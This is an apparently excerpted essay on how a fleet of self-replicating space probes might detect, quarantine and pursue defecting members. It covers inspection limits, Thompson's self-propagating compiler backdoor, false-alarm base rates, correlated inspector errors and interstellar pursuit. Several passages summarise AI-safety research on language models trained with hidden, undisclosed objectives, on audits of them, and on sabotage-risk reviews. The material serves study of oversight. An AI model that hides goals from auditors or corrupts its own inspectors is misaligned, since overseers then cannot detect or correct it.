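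Getting this evidence requires a lot of trust between the two probes. In the theoretical models that Freitas and Gilbreath review, an inspecting arm may have to penetrate the machine it reads and alter its state, then restore what it disturbed. An arm that can do this can also rewrite the machine's controller. In one scheme, by the automata theorist Richard Laing, one machine reads another that is passive, and then they switch roles. Two probes could inspect each other this way, but each would be helpless while being read. A loyal probe has good reason to refuse inspection by a stranger, so refusal alone is not strong evidence of defection.

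A duplicate would let the inspector test the controller in situations that the original has never faced. If the duplicate passes n independent random tests, the inspector can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, so passing a million tests would put the rate below about three in a million. This limit applies only to the kinds of situation tested. A controller that will launch extra daughters once the last enforcer in its system breaks down could pass every test in which the enforcer is working.

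To do better, the inspector has to find out how the controller reaches its decisions. A complete map of its connections isn't enough, just as a list of every neuron in a brain would not reveal what its owner wanted. Freitas and Merkle quote a warning from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that a replicator may contain control processes that nobody recognises as such. Even a thermostat steers a wide range of starting temperatures into a narrow one. Yudkowsky suggested auditing how large a range of states goes into a process and how small a range comes out.

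An inspector could vary a probe's metal supply, survey results and orders from neighbours, then look at what its controller plans. If the controller always plans three ships, something inside it is steering towards that number, whatever its stated goals. The inspector could then trace which internal processes produce that result. This method comes closer to detecting a goal than any hash does, and it works on a controller that has learned. It can still miss a goal that becomes active only in conditions outside the range the inspector tried.

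Researchers have begun to test such audits on current AI systems. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. *AuditBench* (2026) extended the test to 56 models with planted behaviours that they do not disclose when asked. Its automated investigator did best with tools that questioned the models in varied ways, and some techniques that worked well on their own helped it little. These results are encouraging for inspectors that know there is something to find. A probe's equivalent of training data includes centuries of experience, so an inspector could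 match the successful teams' access only if the probe had recorded that experience honestly.

Auditing a model whose goals nobody planted is harder, because there is no known answer to check the result against. In March, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an unredacted version of the AI company Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. In October 2026, METR reviewed a later risk report and, as thezvi noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, questioned the method while affirming that the risk was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher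 risk. A probe controller able to run a star system would not be limited in this way, so its inspectors would need much better evidence about its goals than anyone has now.

### When the builder corrupts the inspector

All these checks assume that the inspector's own instruments work. But a probe makes its instruments in the same factory as everything else, using tools from its parent. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how much damage a corrupt tool can do.

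Thompson's example was a compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into the machine code a computer runs. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so that each version can translate the next. Thompson added two traps to such a compiler. When it translated the program that checks passwords, it inserted a secret password. When it translated the compiler itself, it inserted both traps into the result. After running this compiler once on its own source, he could delete the traps from the source code and they would survive in the machine code. Each new compiler built with it from the clean source would also contain the traps, though nobody could find them by reading that source.

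The idea had a precedent in a 1974 security evaluation of the Multics operating system by Paul Karger and Roger Schell, which *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) cites. According to thaliaarchi, in *Trusting Trust*, Thompson confirmed that he had carried out the attack inside his own organisation. A colleague noticed that the compiler grew by one byte every time it compiled itself, because the trap mishandled a piece of text. The investigators rebuilt the compiler from assembly code, a lower-level language, and removed the trap without knowing it was there.

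A probe could inherit the same kind of trap. Suppose the builder, the software that runs the parent's factory, contains two hidden rules. The first rule adds permission for a third daughter to every launch controller the builder makes. The second adds both rules to every inspector or new builder it makes, along with an instruction to report as clean any machine that contains them.

The daughter starts with a copy of this builder and the founders' signed plans. It reads the plans carefully, finds nothing wrong and has the builder make an inspector from them. The inspector examines the builder and the launch controller and passes both. If a neighbour asks for a hash of the plans, the daughter sends the correct one, and its attestation chip, made in the same factory, signs whatever the neighbour expects. The daughter's controller may be completely loyal and believe its own report. The daughters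 it launches inherit the hidden rules.

Thompson concluded that no amount of checking at the source level protects anyone who uses untrusted code. He added that he could have hidden his trap in an assembler, a loader or even hardware microcode, where it would be even harder to detect (quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson*, 2015). His trap matched a pattern, so a sufficiently unfamiliar compiler would have escaped it. But a builder as intelligent as a probe's controller might recognise an inspector of any design.

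### Building everything twice

The computer scientist David Wheeler (2009) offers a partial remedy in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, which uses a second compiler of independent origin to check the first. For a probe, let S be the signed source code of the builder, A the builder that the probe actually has, and T a compiler from another lineage. The builder includes a compiler, so if A is uncorrupted, it should be identical to the output produced when the builder described by S compiles S.

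1. Use T to translate S. Call the result X.
2. Use X to translate S again. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

X will differ from A because T translates in its own way. But if A is faithful to S, X and A both carry out the same instructions, so they should produce identical output from the same input. Y should therefore match A exactly. If A contains a trap that S does not, Y will lack the trap and the two will not match.

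T can have faults, and even traps of its own, as long as none of them corrupts this particular check. If A and T each have an independent 1 percent chance of carrying a trap, the chance that both do is 1 in 10,000, and the chance that both carry the same one is lower still. The method requires the builder to give the same output every time, because a harmless difference such as a recorded date would also break the match. A match proves only that A corresponds to S, so someone still has to read S and decide whether it is any good.

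The hard part for a probe is finding an independent T. The founders could include one in the original cargo, but after a few generations every copy has passed through the builders it is supposed to check. The daughter could write a new one, which would work only if the trap failed to recognise it. It could also ask a distant lineage to send one by radio. In each case T would still run on a processor from the parent's factory, which might itself contain the trap.

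Ruling out a trap in the local processor requires either using a processor from somewhere else or checking the local one. Checking hardware is much less precise than comparing files, because even two untampered processors are never identical, and a trap might need only a few extra components among billions.

The learned controller is harder to check because its source is more like a set of training data and a learning procedure than a program. If the founders made the training exactly repeatable, a probe could rerun it with independent tools, compare the results, and then replay the log of everything that happened since training. This would expose a builder that had tampered with the controller, but not a goal that the training had produced by accident.

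A newly settled system has one factory, and everything in it comes from one parent. Before launch, the fleet could give each daughter a small inspection unit from an unrelated lineage's factory, if one were close enough to supply it. This would add some mass, but the daughter would have at least one instrument that its parent did not make. The daughter would have to keep the unit running for centuries without its own workshop, because every repair with local parts would restore some of the dependence on its parent that the unit was meant to remove.

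## Destroying or quarantining a probe, and the cost of mistakes

None of these inspections gives an enforcer certainty, so its response has to allow for error. Two options are milder than quarantine or culling. The enforcer can repair the probe and leave it at work, or it can suspend replication, which stops the probe from building daughters but lets it go on mining, surveying and communicating with its neighbours. The table compares these options with quarantine and destruction. Permanent sterilisation, the other form of culling, is more severe than quarantine but less severe than destruction.

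| Response | Can the enforcer undo it? | Main cost | If the suspect resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Yes, if it recorded the earlier state | Close access and the right tools | Repair fails, because it needs cooperation |
| Suspension of replication | Yes | Delayed daughters | The suspect may build a hidden factory |
| Quarantine | Yes, except for the lost time | A guard for as long as it lasts | The guard must be stronger than the suspect |
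| Destruction | No, unless it saved the controller | The probe and all it has learned | A fight that the enforcer may lose |

Living cells try to repair themselves before they self-destruct, but the NASA summer study on replicating factories, available as NSS's *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), suggests a harsher rule. Machines would repair and supply others built like themselves, but disable and dismantle any whose structure differed greatly, including one of their own kind that was severely damaged. Under that rule, enforcers would destroy a radiation-damaged probe they might have been able to repair.

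Destroying a probe need not waste all of it. The study describes a hypothetical "universal destructor" that takes foreign machines apart, stockpiles the parts and stores the information. An enforcer that saved a complete copy of a probe's controller could restart it if new evidence cleared the probe, but the enforcer would have to guard an archive of suspected defectors.

A suspect probe becomes better able to resist as its industry grows. A probe like Freitas's starts with only a 443-tonne seed factory, but 500 years later it has an industrial base. The NASA team noted that a factory, unlike a living body, generates its energy centrally, so cutting the main power line could stop it unless the machine had found a way around the cut-off. A built-in code that disabled any newly built deviant probe would act before the probe could fight, but only if the parent's factory had installed it unaltered.

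### Why most condemned probes would be innocent

Before choosing a response, an enforcer needs to know how likely a flagged probe is to be deviant. Suppose, for illustration, that filling the galaxy takes 100 billion replications, that one new probe in a million is deviant, and that inspectors examine each probe once. They detect 99 percent of deviants and raise a false alarm on one sound probe in 10,000.

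The fleet then produces 100,000 deviants, of which inspectors condemn 99,000 and miss 1,000. They also condemn about 10 million of the almost 100 billion sound probes, because even a tiny error rate produces many errors across that many probes. Only about 1 percent of the roughly 10.1 million condemned probes are deviant.

Any search for something rare has this problem. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a computer network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them from intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught 70 percent of intrusions, that share would fall only to 58 percent, so the share depends far more on false alarms than on missed intrusions. Axelsson also expected most human operators to lose faith in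 a system once half its alarms were false. Enforcers that learn from experience might also start to ignore their alarms.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) compares two groups of 10,000 people who take the same lie-detector test. In the first group, 10 people are spies, and between 95 and 99.5 percent of those who fail are innocent. In the second, 5,000 are criminals, and between 83 and 98 percent of those who fail are guilty. Inspectors would therefore do better to act on an alarm when they already have another reason to suspect a probe. If neighbours' observations have already established a one in ten chance that a probe is deviant, the same alarm raises that chance to 99.9 percent.

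More reliable copying increases the number of sound probes condemned for each deviant caught. Wiley argues from the number of cell divisions in a human body that a galaxy-wide fleet's risk of a runaway lineage is about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer. If deviants are that rare, the fleet will probably contain none, and inspectors with the same false alarm rate will still condemn 10 million sound probes.

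Culling could still make sense if deviants are as common as one in a million. The fleet would lose about 101 sound probes for each deviant it stops, but the total loss of 10 million is only one probe in 10,000, and a deviant that escapes might found a lineage of billions. If only numbers counted, an enforcer should cull whenever sparing a deviant would do more harm than destroying 101 sound probes. The case is much weaker if controllers have moral standing, since the fleet would be killing 10 million innocent minds. Repeated inspections also increase the losses. A sound probe inspected 1,000 times would have nearly a 10 percent chance of being condemned, even if the errors were independent.

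The fleet could instead require two independent inspections to agree before it destroys a probe. The chance of condemning a sound probe then falls to one in 100 million, so inspectors condemn only about 1,000 of them. They also condemn about 98,000 deviants, so about 99 percent of condemned probes are deviant. However, about 2,000 deviants get through, compared with 1,000 under a single inspection. If an alarm from either inspection were enough to condemn a probe, only about 10 deviants would get through, but inspectors would condemn about 20 million sound probes.

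### When two inspectors make the same mistake

The benefit of a second inspection depends on the two inspectors making their mistakes independently. If each has a false alarm rate q and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both condemn a sound probe is q² + ρq(1 − q). When q is 1/10,000, even a slight correlation makes the second term much larger than the first.

| Correlation between errors | Sound probes condemned | Share of condemned probes that are guilty |
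|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 101,000 | 49% |
| 0.21 | 2.1 million | 4.5% |
| 0.56 | 5.6 million | 1.7% |

The two highest correlations come from experiments with AI models that judge other models' answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges based on five small models. Those ten carried about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, and at that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above five. Three much more accurate models from different companies had a correlation of 0.56, and they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

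The judges in Hossain's experiments were wrong on roughly 8 to 37 percent of items, so their correlations may not apply to inspectors that raise a false alarm only once in 10,000 cases. But the table shows that inspectors would need a correlation well below 0.01 to keep most of the benefit.

It is less clear how a fleet could get correlations that low. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors if they have the same developer or base architecture, which supports using inspectors from unrelated lineages. It also found that more accurate models share more errors. Hossain and colleagues saw the same tendency, but found that leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those from the same company. Pairing a leading model with a small one gave a correlation of only 0.07. A fleet might therefore gain by keeping a cruder inspector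 of a very different kind alongside its best one.

Some shared errors come from the task itself. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programmers independently wrote a missile-defence program from the same specification, and their versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). In a million test cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of these failures traced back to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Likewise, two unrelated inspectors could both condemn a sound probe because a charter rule is unclear.

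Redundancy still helped in that experiment. Groups of three programs that decided by majority vote averaged 131 failures, compared with 387 for single programs. A second inspection is therefore useful even if it shares some errors with the first, but enforcers can't treat agreement between the two as near-proof of guilt.

Forethought describes an extreme case in which identical enforcers in every settled system share a bug. Using several designs would limit the damage, but each new design could have a serious flaw that might let one system go rogue.

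### How many can escape before a lineage spreads

A missed deviant does less harm if inspectors usually catch its descendants. Suppose each deviant builds m daughters, and each daughter has a chance e of escaping culling long enough to build its own. Each deviant then leaves an average of R = m × e daughters that reproduce, and an average of Rⁿ such descendants in the nth generation.

If R is below 1, that expected number shrinks towards zero. The chance that any descendants remain can't be larger than the expected number of them, so it also shrinks to zero and the lineage dies out. If R is above 1, the lineage may die out early by bad luck, but it has a real chance of spreading until it runs out of places to settle. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* gives a similar condition for probes in general, which keep expanding as long as they replicate faster than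 they fail.

Enforcers can contain a deviant's lineage by catching more than half of its daughters if it builds 2, more than 90 percent if it builds 10, and more than 99 percent if it builds 100. At Freitas's rate of one probe every 500 years, a single factory would take 50,000 years to build 100 daughters, so the deviant would need either a very long undisturbed period or many extra factories to reach that number.

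Because of this threshold, enforcers can safely demand more proof before acting against slow replicators than against fast ones. If a single inspection misses 1 percent of deviants, a lineage with 100 daughters per probe has R = 1. Requiring two inspections to agree raises the miss rate e to 1.99 percent and R to 1.99. A single deviant that escaped would then have about a four in five chance of founding a lineage that nearly doubles every generation. For a deviant with 10 daughters, the same change raises R only from 0.1 to about 0.2, and the lineage still dies out quickly.

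The assumption that each daughter escapes or fails to escape independently is weak. Suppose that 1 percent of deviants have a fault that no inspector recognises and that their daughters inherit, while inspectors catch all the others. The average escape rate is still 1 percent. With 10 daughters per deviant, the formula gives R = 0.1, which implies containment. But lineages with the unrecognised fault have R = 10, so they grow tenfold every generation. The 1,000 deviants that a single inspection misses might all have this fault.

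Sister probes might also escape together because they settled in a region where the enforcers had broken down. Whether a fleet can contain defectors depends on the escape rate in the lineages that are hardest to catch, which can't be determined from the fleet's average.

### How culling could start a war

A probe that expects to be destroyed has a strong reason to attack. Let w be the chance that it survives a fight with the enforcer, and r the chance that it survives if it submits. If survival is its only goal, it fights when w is greater than r. A sound probe awaiting inspection has a 99.99 percent chance of passing, so it has almost no reason to fight. Once an enforcer has condemned it to immediate destruction, r is zero, and it fights if it has any chance of surviving. A probe that can predict it will be condemned does best to attack before the enforcer is ready.

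Loyalty to the charter doesn't remove this incentive. A loyal probe might accept destruction if it thought the charter required it. But if only 1 percent of condemned probes are guilty, the probe has good reason to think the enforcer is wrong, and it could sincerely conclude that defending itself also protects the charter.

An enforcer that expects this has a reason to attack without warning, perhaps before a second inspection. Its approach may also look hostile. NSS's copy of the NASA study describes how a machine could use false signals of kinship to get close enough to another to disable and dismantle it. A sound probe might therefore fire on a genuine inspector out of caution.

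One mistaken attack can start a wider conflict among neighbouring probes. A probe that sees an enforcer destroy an apparently healthy neighbour may judge the enforcer deviant and attack it, and the enforcer's allies may then condemn the attacker. If each wrongful attack provokes k more on average, and k is below 1, the average total is 1/(1 − k) attacks, including the first. This is 2 attacks if k is 0.5 and 10 if k is 0.9. If k is above 1, the fighting can spread without limit, especially between two lineages that each judge the other deviant.

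A faulty inspector could cause far more damage than ordinary false alarms. The false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 assumes a working inspector. If an inspector's reference design became corrupt, it might condemn almost every sound probe it examined, and could destroy a healthy neighbourhood by itself. If it broadcast its verdicts, neighbours that acted on them without checking would also destroy sound probes.

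One safeguard would be to suspend any inspector that condemned an unusual number of probes until others had examined it. If one probe in a million is deviant, an inspector that condemns 20 unrelated neighbours in a row is almost certainly broken. But 20 probes built by the same parent could all have inherited a real defect, and the safeguard would then suspend the inspector that found it.

Mistaken culling resembles autoimmune disease, in which the immune system attacks healthy tissue. In Wired (2000), the computer scientist Bill Joy argued that nothing could prevent Eric Drexler's proposed nanotechnological shield against dangerous replicators from developing autoimmune problems and attacking the biosphere. His claim is too strong if applied to immune systems in general, since most never seriously harm their owners. But an enforcer that replicates could carry its fault to other stars, while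 an autoimmune disease is confined to one body.

### Quarantine first or swift destruction

Quarantine removes much of a sound probe's incentive to fight. If the probe knows that a second, independent inspection will almost certainly clear it, it should wait unless it is almost certain to win a fight. A deviant has only about a 1 percent chance of passing, so it still has reason to resist. Resistance would therefore be better evidence of deviance than if every suspect faced destruction.

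A fleet could quarantine a probe after the first alarm and destroy it only after a second. About 10.1 million probes, or one in 10,000, would spend time in quarantine. Waiting ten years for a second assessment from the next star would do little harm to a sound probe. If the inspectors' errors were independent, the fleet would wrongly destroy about 1,000 probes instead of 10 million.

Computer security involves a similar compromise. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every alarm is too costly when hackers are rare, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies instead.

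The argument for destroying a suspect probe quickly is that it could use any delay to escape or do something irreversible. Forethought argues that interstellar justice must be swift and local, and that punishment would be useless against anyone able to destroy the universe. It calls for enforcement reliable enough that the expected number of failures over the whole future is well below one. The 1,000 deviant probes that slip past a single inspection far exceed that limit.

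Suppose 1 percent of quarantined deviants escape before the second inspection. Including those that the second inspection wrongly clears, about 2,000 more deviants survive than under immediate destruction, but about 10 million more sound probes survive too. Immediate destruction is then better only if each surviving deviant does more harm than the loss of about 5,000 sound probes. If 10 percent escape, that threshold falls to about 900 sound probes.

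Whether a deviant could do that much harm depends mainly on the containment threshold. If each deviant makes 10 daughters and each daughter has a 2 percent chance of escape, a surviving deviant leaves an average of only 0.25 descendants that reproduce, across all later generations. In a lineage above the threshold, it could leave billions. Quarantine is therefore the better first response when replication is slow and the enforcer is much stronger than the suspect. The case for acting quickly is strongest when a suspect is about to launch.

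Even then, the enforcer may be able to destroy the ship and spare the probe. An innocent probe would lose up to 500 years of work, but its controller would survive and could build another ship. This compromise won't work if the suspect seems to be preparing something irreversible that it could do without leaving its system. The enforcer might then have to destroy the probe after a single alarm, knowing that it is probably innocent.

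## Whether enforcers can catch a lineage across light-years

An enforcer can destroy a ship before launch only if it is already in the same system. If the nearest enforcer is at another star, the suspect may be gone before anyone arrives. The case against remote enforcement has four premises:

1. News of a defection travels no faster than light.
2. Deviants can travel about as fast as their pursuers.
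3. Pursuers must also stop to refuel and replicate.
4. Unsettled space lies ahead of the deviants.

If all four hold, nobody ever fully catches a lineage that has escaped from its first system.

Phil Torres makes a similar argument about human settlers in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018). He expects populations around different stars to diverge until they no longer trust one another, and doubts that any government could keep the peace between them. Police who arrived three weeks after a robbery would be useless, and interstellar police would take far longer. A signal sent from Earth in 2018 to the planet Gliese 581 d, about 20 light-years away, would arrive in 2038, while a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would arrive near the end of the century.

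### How long a chase takes

Suppose a deviant leaves its system at speed v, flying directly away from an enforcer at distance D. Light from the launch reaches the enforcer after a time D/c, where c is the speed of light. The enforcer takes a further time R to respond, then follows at speed w. At time t after the launch, the deviant is D + vt from the enforcer's star, and the pursuer has covered w(t − D/c − R). The pursuer catches up when these are equal, which gives

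t = (D + w(D/c + R)) / (w − v)

If w is not greater than v, the pursuer never catches up.

Suppose a deviant probe launches D = 5 light-years from an enforcer and flies directly away at v = 0.5c. The enforcer sees the launch 5 years later, takes R = 10 years to respond, and sends a pursuer at w = 0.6c. When the pursuer leaves in year 15, the deviant is 12.5 light-years ahead. The pursuer gains 0.1 light-years per year, so it needs 125 years to close the gap. It catches the deviant 140 years after the deviant's launch, when the deviant has flown 70 light-years.

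The result is very sensitive to the difference in speed. At 0.51c, the pursuer would need 1,265 years. Each extra year of preparation also adds six years to the chase. If the enforcer had to build its ship from scratch, which takes Freitas's factory 500 years, capture would take 3,080 years and 1,540 light-years of flight. A fleet meant for pursuit therefore has to keep ships ready.

The formula also assumes the pursuer can follow a ship that is coasting with its engine off. Wiley thinks one probe could not easily catch another between the stars and that encounters would realistically happen only inside star systems, which would make stops more important to the pursuit than flights.

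Suppose stars lie 5 light-years apart and both ships must spend 500 years at each one, including the star the deviant has just left. The pursuer still gains only 1 year and 8 months on each flight, so it again catches up after 70 light-years, but this takes 7,140 years. If the deviants launch two ships from every stop, by then they will be about to launch up to 16,384 ships. The pursuers would have to multiply just as fast and follow every branch.

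A small difference in the length of stops can outweigh the pursuer's extra speed. A pursuer that flies 20 percent faster than the deviant never catches up if it needs two more years at every stop, but it catches the deviant at the next star if its stop is 25 years shorter. This favours the deviants, because selection for replication shortens their stops, while a pursuer may also have to build weapons and inspection equipment.

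A pursuer that carries enough fuel to skip the first stop has a much better chance. It can fly the 10 light-years to the deviant's first destination and arrive in year 32, about 22 years after the deviant. At Freitas's rate of replication, the deviant would still be centuries from launching a daughter. If the deviant could replicate in 20 years, its daughters would already have left.

### Faster pursuers

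*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a plan to send replicators to other galaxies at speeds limited by braking. A fixed launcher, such as a long row of magnets or a laser, accelerates the probe, so the probe only has to carry the fuel to stop. For a 30-gram replicator, the paper settles on speeds of 0.5c with fission rockets, 0.8c with fusion and 0.99c with antimatter.

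A faster probe has to be much heavier, because the mass of fuel it needs to stop rises steeply with its speed. A fusion probe designed for 0.5c weighs 20 kilograms, fuel included, but one designed for 0.8c weighs 13.6 tonnes. The same equation gives about 110 kilograms at 0.6c, so the pursuer in the example would have to be more than five times as heavy as the ship it was chasing. Loyal probes might well be able to launch the heavier ship, since a deviant leaving a young colony has only the launcher it has had time to build, while its pursuers may come from systems with thousands of years of industry. But once a deviant has an industry of its own, it can travel just as fast.

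A pursuer that only has to destroy its target doesn't need to brake. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), in an essay on war between galaxies, describes missiles that fly at 0.9c or more, steer with their own sensors and destroy whatever they hit by impact. At 0.99c, such a missile would catch the deviant in the example after about 40 years and 20 light-years, if it could find the deviant. But a missile cannot inspect or quarantine a suspect. An enforcer that relies on missiles has to decide whether to destroy the suspect on evidence several years old, without the second inspection that protects most innocent probes.

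Pursuers also have an advantage while technology is still improving. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, JordanStone (2025) expects the first interstellar settlers to travel so slowly that later ships could overtake them. A ship travelling at 0.5c would catch one that left 50 years earlier at 0.05c within 6 years of its own launch, less than 3 light-years from the start. But this advantage disappears once every lineage has reached the limits of engineering, which would be the case for most of a galactic expansion.

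Deviants can also skip stops, which makes them harder to chase. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that, apart from the risk of hitting dust, a long flight differs from a short one mainly in how long it takes. A civilisation could therefore send probes directly to very distant targets, and two or three generations of probes would be enough to reach nearly every star in a galaxy. Pursuers would not find a deviant that did this at the next star, and each of its ships would need a separate pursuer.

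The same method would help the loyal fleet if the fleet used it first. Two or three generations would offer far fewer opportunities for copying errors and selection than 20,000 hops. Settling first would also leave few empty stars for a later defector. But dust is much thicker inside a galaxy than between galaxies, so ships might have to fly more slowly or carry shields.

### The race inside the first system

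Even if no ship escapes, the enforcers have to deal with what the deviant builds at home before they arrive. Suppose they are 5 light-years away, respond at once and travel at 0.5c. News takes 5 years to reach them and the flight takes 10, so they arrive 15 years after the deviation. A population of machines that doubles every year will have grown about 33,000-fold by then. If it began as a 443-tonne seed like Freitas's, it will weigh 14.5 million tonnes, which is more than the weight of a fully fuelled Freitas starship. If the enforcers delayed their response by ten years, the population would grow about 34-million-fold before they arrived.

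The outcome depends mainly on how the doubling time compares with the delay. The table shows what a seed of that size could do.

| Doubling time | Growth in 15 years | Time to use up a planet the mass of Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| 500 years | 2 percent | 30,000 years |
| 5 years | 8-fold | 300 years |
| 1 year | 33,000-fold | 59 years |
| 1 month | The planet runs out first | 5 years |

At the slow replication rate Freitas describes, the light-speed delay hardly matters. But if the machines double every month, they will have consumed the planet about when the enforcers learn of the defection.

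Armstrong and Sandberg's model is closer to the fast end. Their machines take Mercury apart to surround the Sun with solar collectors. They start with one square kilometre of panels and take five years to turn each batch of ore into working collectors. The planet is gone in 31 years, and the last of its ore becomes collectors five years later. Over those 36 years the collecting area grows about 4 × 10¹⁶-fold, doubling every eight months on average. JordanStone calls the five-year step extremely conservative for an economy with advanced AI and robots, and would expect it to take days or weeks, though a scarce material might slow the work.

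Enforcers that respond at once and fly at 0.5c need three years for every light-year of distance, so only those within 12 light-years would arrive before such a swarm was complete. After that, they would have almost no chance of catching the probes it launched. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about six hours of the swarm's output could launch 1.5 billion fusion-braked probes at 0.8c. If each replicator weighed 500 tonnes, which they take from Freitas as an upper limit, launching that many would take 11,400 years, but the swarm would still launch one every four minutes.

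Enforcers could gain time by acting on signs that a launch is being prepared. With the earlier figures, a response time of 10 years and a speed of 0.6c, they would arrive before the launch if the preparations became visible at least 23 years ahead of it. This would be easy against a ship that takes 500 years to build. Seeing the work from another star also looks feasible. Millidge estimates that a group of telescopes spread over 100 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun could make out a one-kilometre object in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away. By the same optics, an array about 30,000 kilometres across could make out an object of that size from 5 light-years, if it collected enough light. But a licensed ship under construction looks much like an unlicensed one, so enforcers that set out early would often be acting against innocent probes.

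The suspect may also see the enforcers coming. Light from their launch takes 5 years to arrive and their ships take 10, so the suspect has 5 years to prepare or flee. If the ships travelled at 0.99c, it would have only 18 days. *Hidden universal expansion*, a blog post by Armstrong, considers the same problem for an expanding civilisation. If its neighbours saw it coming, they might launch ships that it could never catch, and develop new weapons during the flight. It would therefore do best to hide until it had them surrounded. Enforcers could likewise keep a verdict secret until they had ships on every side of the suspect, though secret verdicts would make honest probes more suspicious of one another.

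### Shadows and enclosures

Wiley considered whether mutant probes could catch healthy ones, the reverse of enforcers hunting mutants. The scientists Chyba and Hand had argued in 2005 that mutants would prey on healthy probes and stall the exploration of the galaxy. Wiley replied that predators on Earth limit their prey because they can catch it. Prey animals rest and eat, and they don't spend their lives running outward from a single point at top speed, as exploring probes would. Predatory probes would also have to stop to replicate. Those that stopped less often might overtake healthy probes in one direction, but not in all directions at once.

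Healthy probes spread outward in a roughly disc-shaped region, since the galaxy is fairly flat. The predators spread in a second disc, which starts later from the star where the first mutant arose. If the second disc grows no faster than the first, it can never cover the first disc while the healthy probes still have open space to expand into.

The predators can still block part of the expansion. When they reach the edge of the healthy probes' disc, they stop it from advancing there, and the region beyond, which Wiley calls a shadow, stays unexplored. If predators arise independently at enough places around the homeworld, they enclose the healthy probes completely. Wiley doubts this would happen, because it requires many separate mutations that good engineering should make rare.

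In a fleet that polices itself, the defectors are the prey and the enforcers are the hunters. Wiley's result then supports the pessimists about pursuit, because enforcers that set out after a front moving away from them cannot overtake it on all sides. But it also shows that enforcers can contain a defecting lineage without overtaking it. Enforcers that reach the stars ahead of the lineage block it from the space beyond them, and enforcers on every side enclose it. Loyal probes already occupy most of the settled region, so enforcers don't have to wait for chance mutations to put them in position, and a defector that arises deep inside that region is surrounded from the start.

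The enforcers' chances depend heavily on where defectors arise. If the fleet has settled a flat disc 10,000 light-years in radius, only about one system in 1,000 lies in the frontier, taken here as the outermost 5 light-years. If controllers change their goals through long experience, at the same rate everywhere, about 999 defectors in 1,000 will be surrounded by loyal neighbours. If defection comes from copying errors, nearly all of it will happen at the frontier, because that is where probes are still building daughters for new stars.

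A defector at the frontier has open space ahead. If its lineage spreads slightly faster than the loyal one but cannot take systems that loyal probes already hold, it will advance outward and sideways along the frontier and cut the loyal probes off from the stars beyond. If its speed is s times theirs, it will have spread through an angle of √(s² − 1) × ln(r/r₀) radians on each side by the time the frontier has moved from radius r₀ to r. A lineage that is 1 percent faster and arises 1,000 light-years from the centre would hold 18 percent of the frontier at 50,000 light-years. One that is 10 percent faster would hold 57 percent.

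Deviant probes would eventually run out of new stars in a finite galaxy, which limits the chase. Wiley concedes that the enforcers would eventually wipe out the deviants if the enforcers were perfectly lethal and the deviants defenceless, but sees no reason to assume either. The hunt could also take millions of years, and probes that can coast for long enough could leave the galaxy. A probe travelling at 0.5c would reach Andromeda in 5 million years, and Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would send probes much further.

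These arguments concern territory. How many hunters and hunted could coexist inside it is a question for population models.

### Attack and defence between neighbouring stars

Enclosure works only if loyal probes can hold the systems they occupy. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, Milan Ćirković argues that they could. He says the defenders of a planetary system would have an overwhelming advantage in reconnaissance, supply and the ability to concentrate their forces, unless the attackers had far better technology.

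Millidge reaches a similar conclusion for war between galaxies. Invaders have to slow down by pointing their exhaust at the defenders, which makes them visible for what may be thousands of years. They also arrive without any industry, while the defenders already have theirs in place. Missiles don't have to slow down, but defenders only need to blind them and nudge them off course with a laser, because space is so empty that a deflected missile will probably hit nothing else.

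Millidge expects the defenders' advantage to be much smaller between neighbouring stars. Lasers become far more dangerous because their targets have less time to move. An enforcer 5 light-years away sees a deviant's factory where it was five years earlier, and its laser beam takes another five years to arrive. A factory in open space that had changed its speed by one metre per second could drift more than 300,000 kilometres from its predicted position in those ten years. A factory on a moon lacks this protection because the moon's orbit is predictable. Enforcers with a powerful enough laser could strike it ten years after the defection, five years sooner than ships travelling at half the speed of light could reach it. If the deviant's machines doubled every year, they would have grown about 1,000-fold when the laser struck, compared with 33,000-fold when the ships arrived.

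JordanStone goes further and predicts that attackers will have the upper hand in conflicts between stars, because destruction has always been easier than construction. Countries take centuries to build, but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. This seems right for a civilisation concentrated on a few planets. But for widely spread machines that can rebuild themselves, the argument relies on weapons that may not be physically possible, such as a vacuum collapse spreading at the speed of light.

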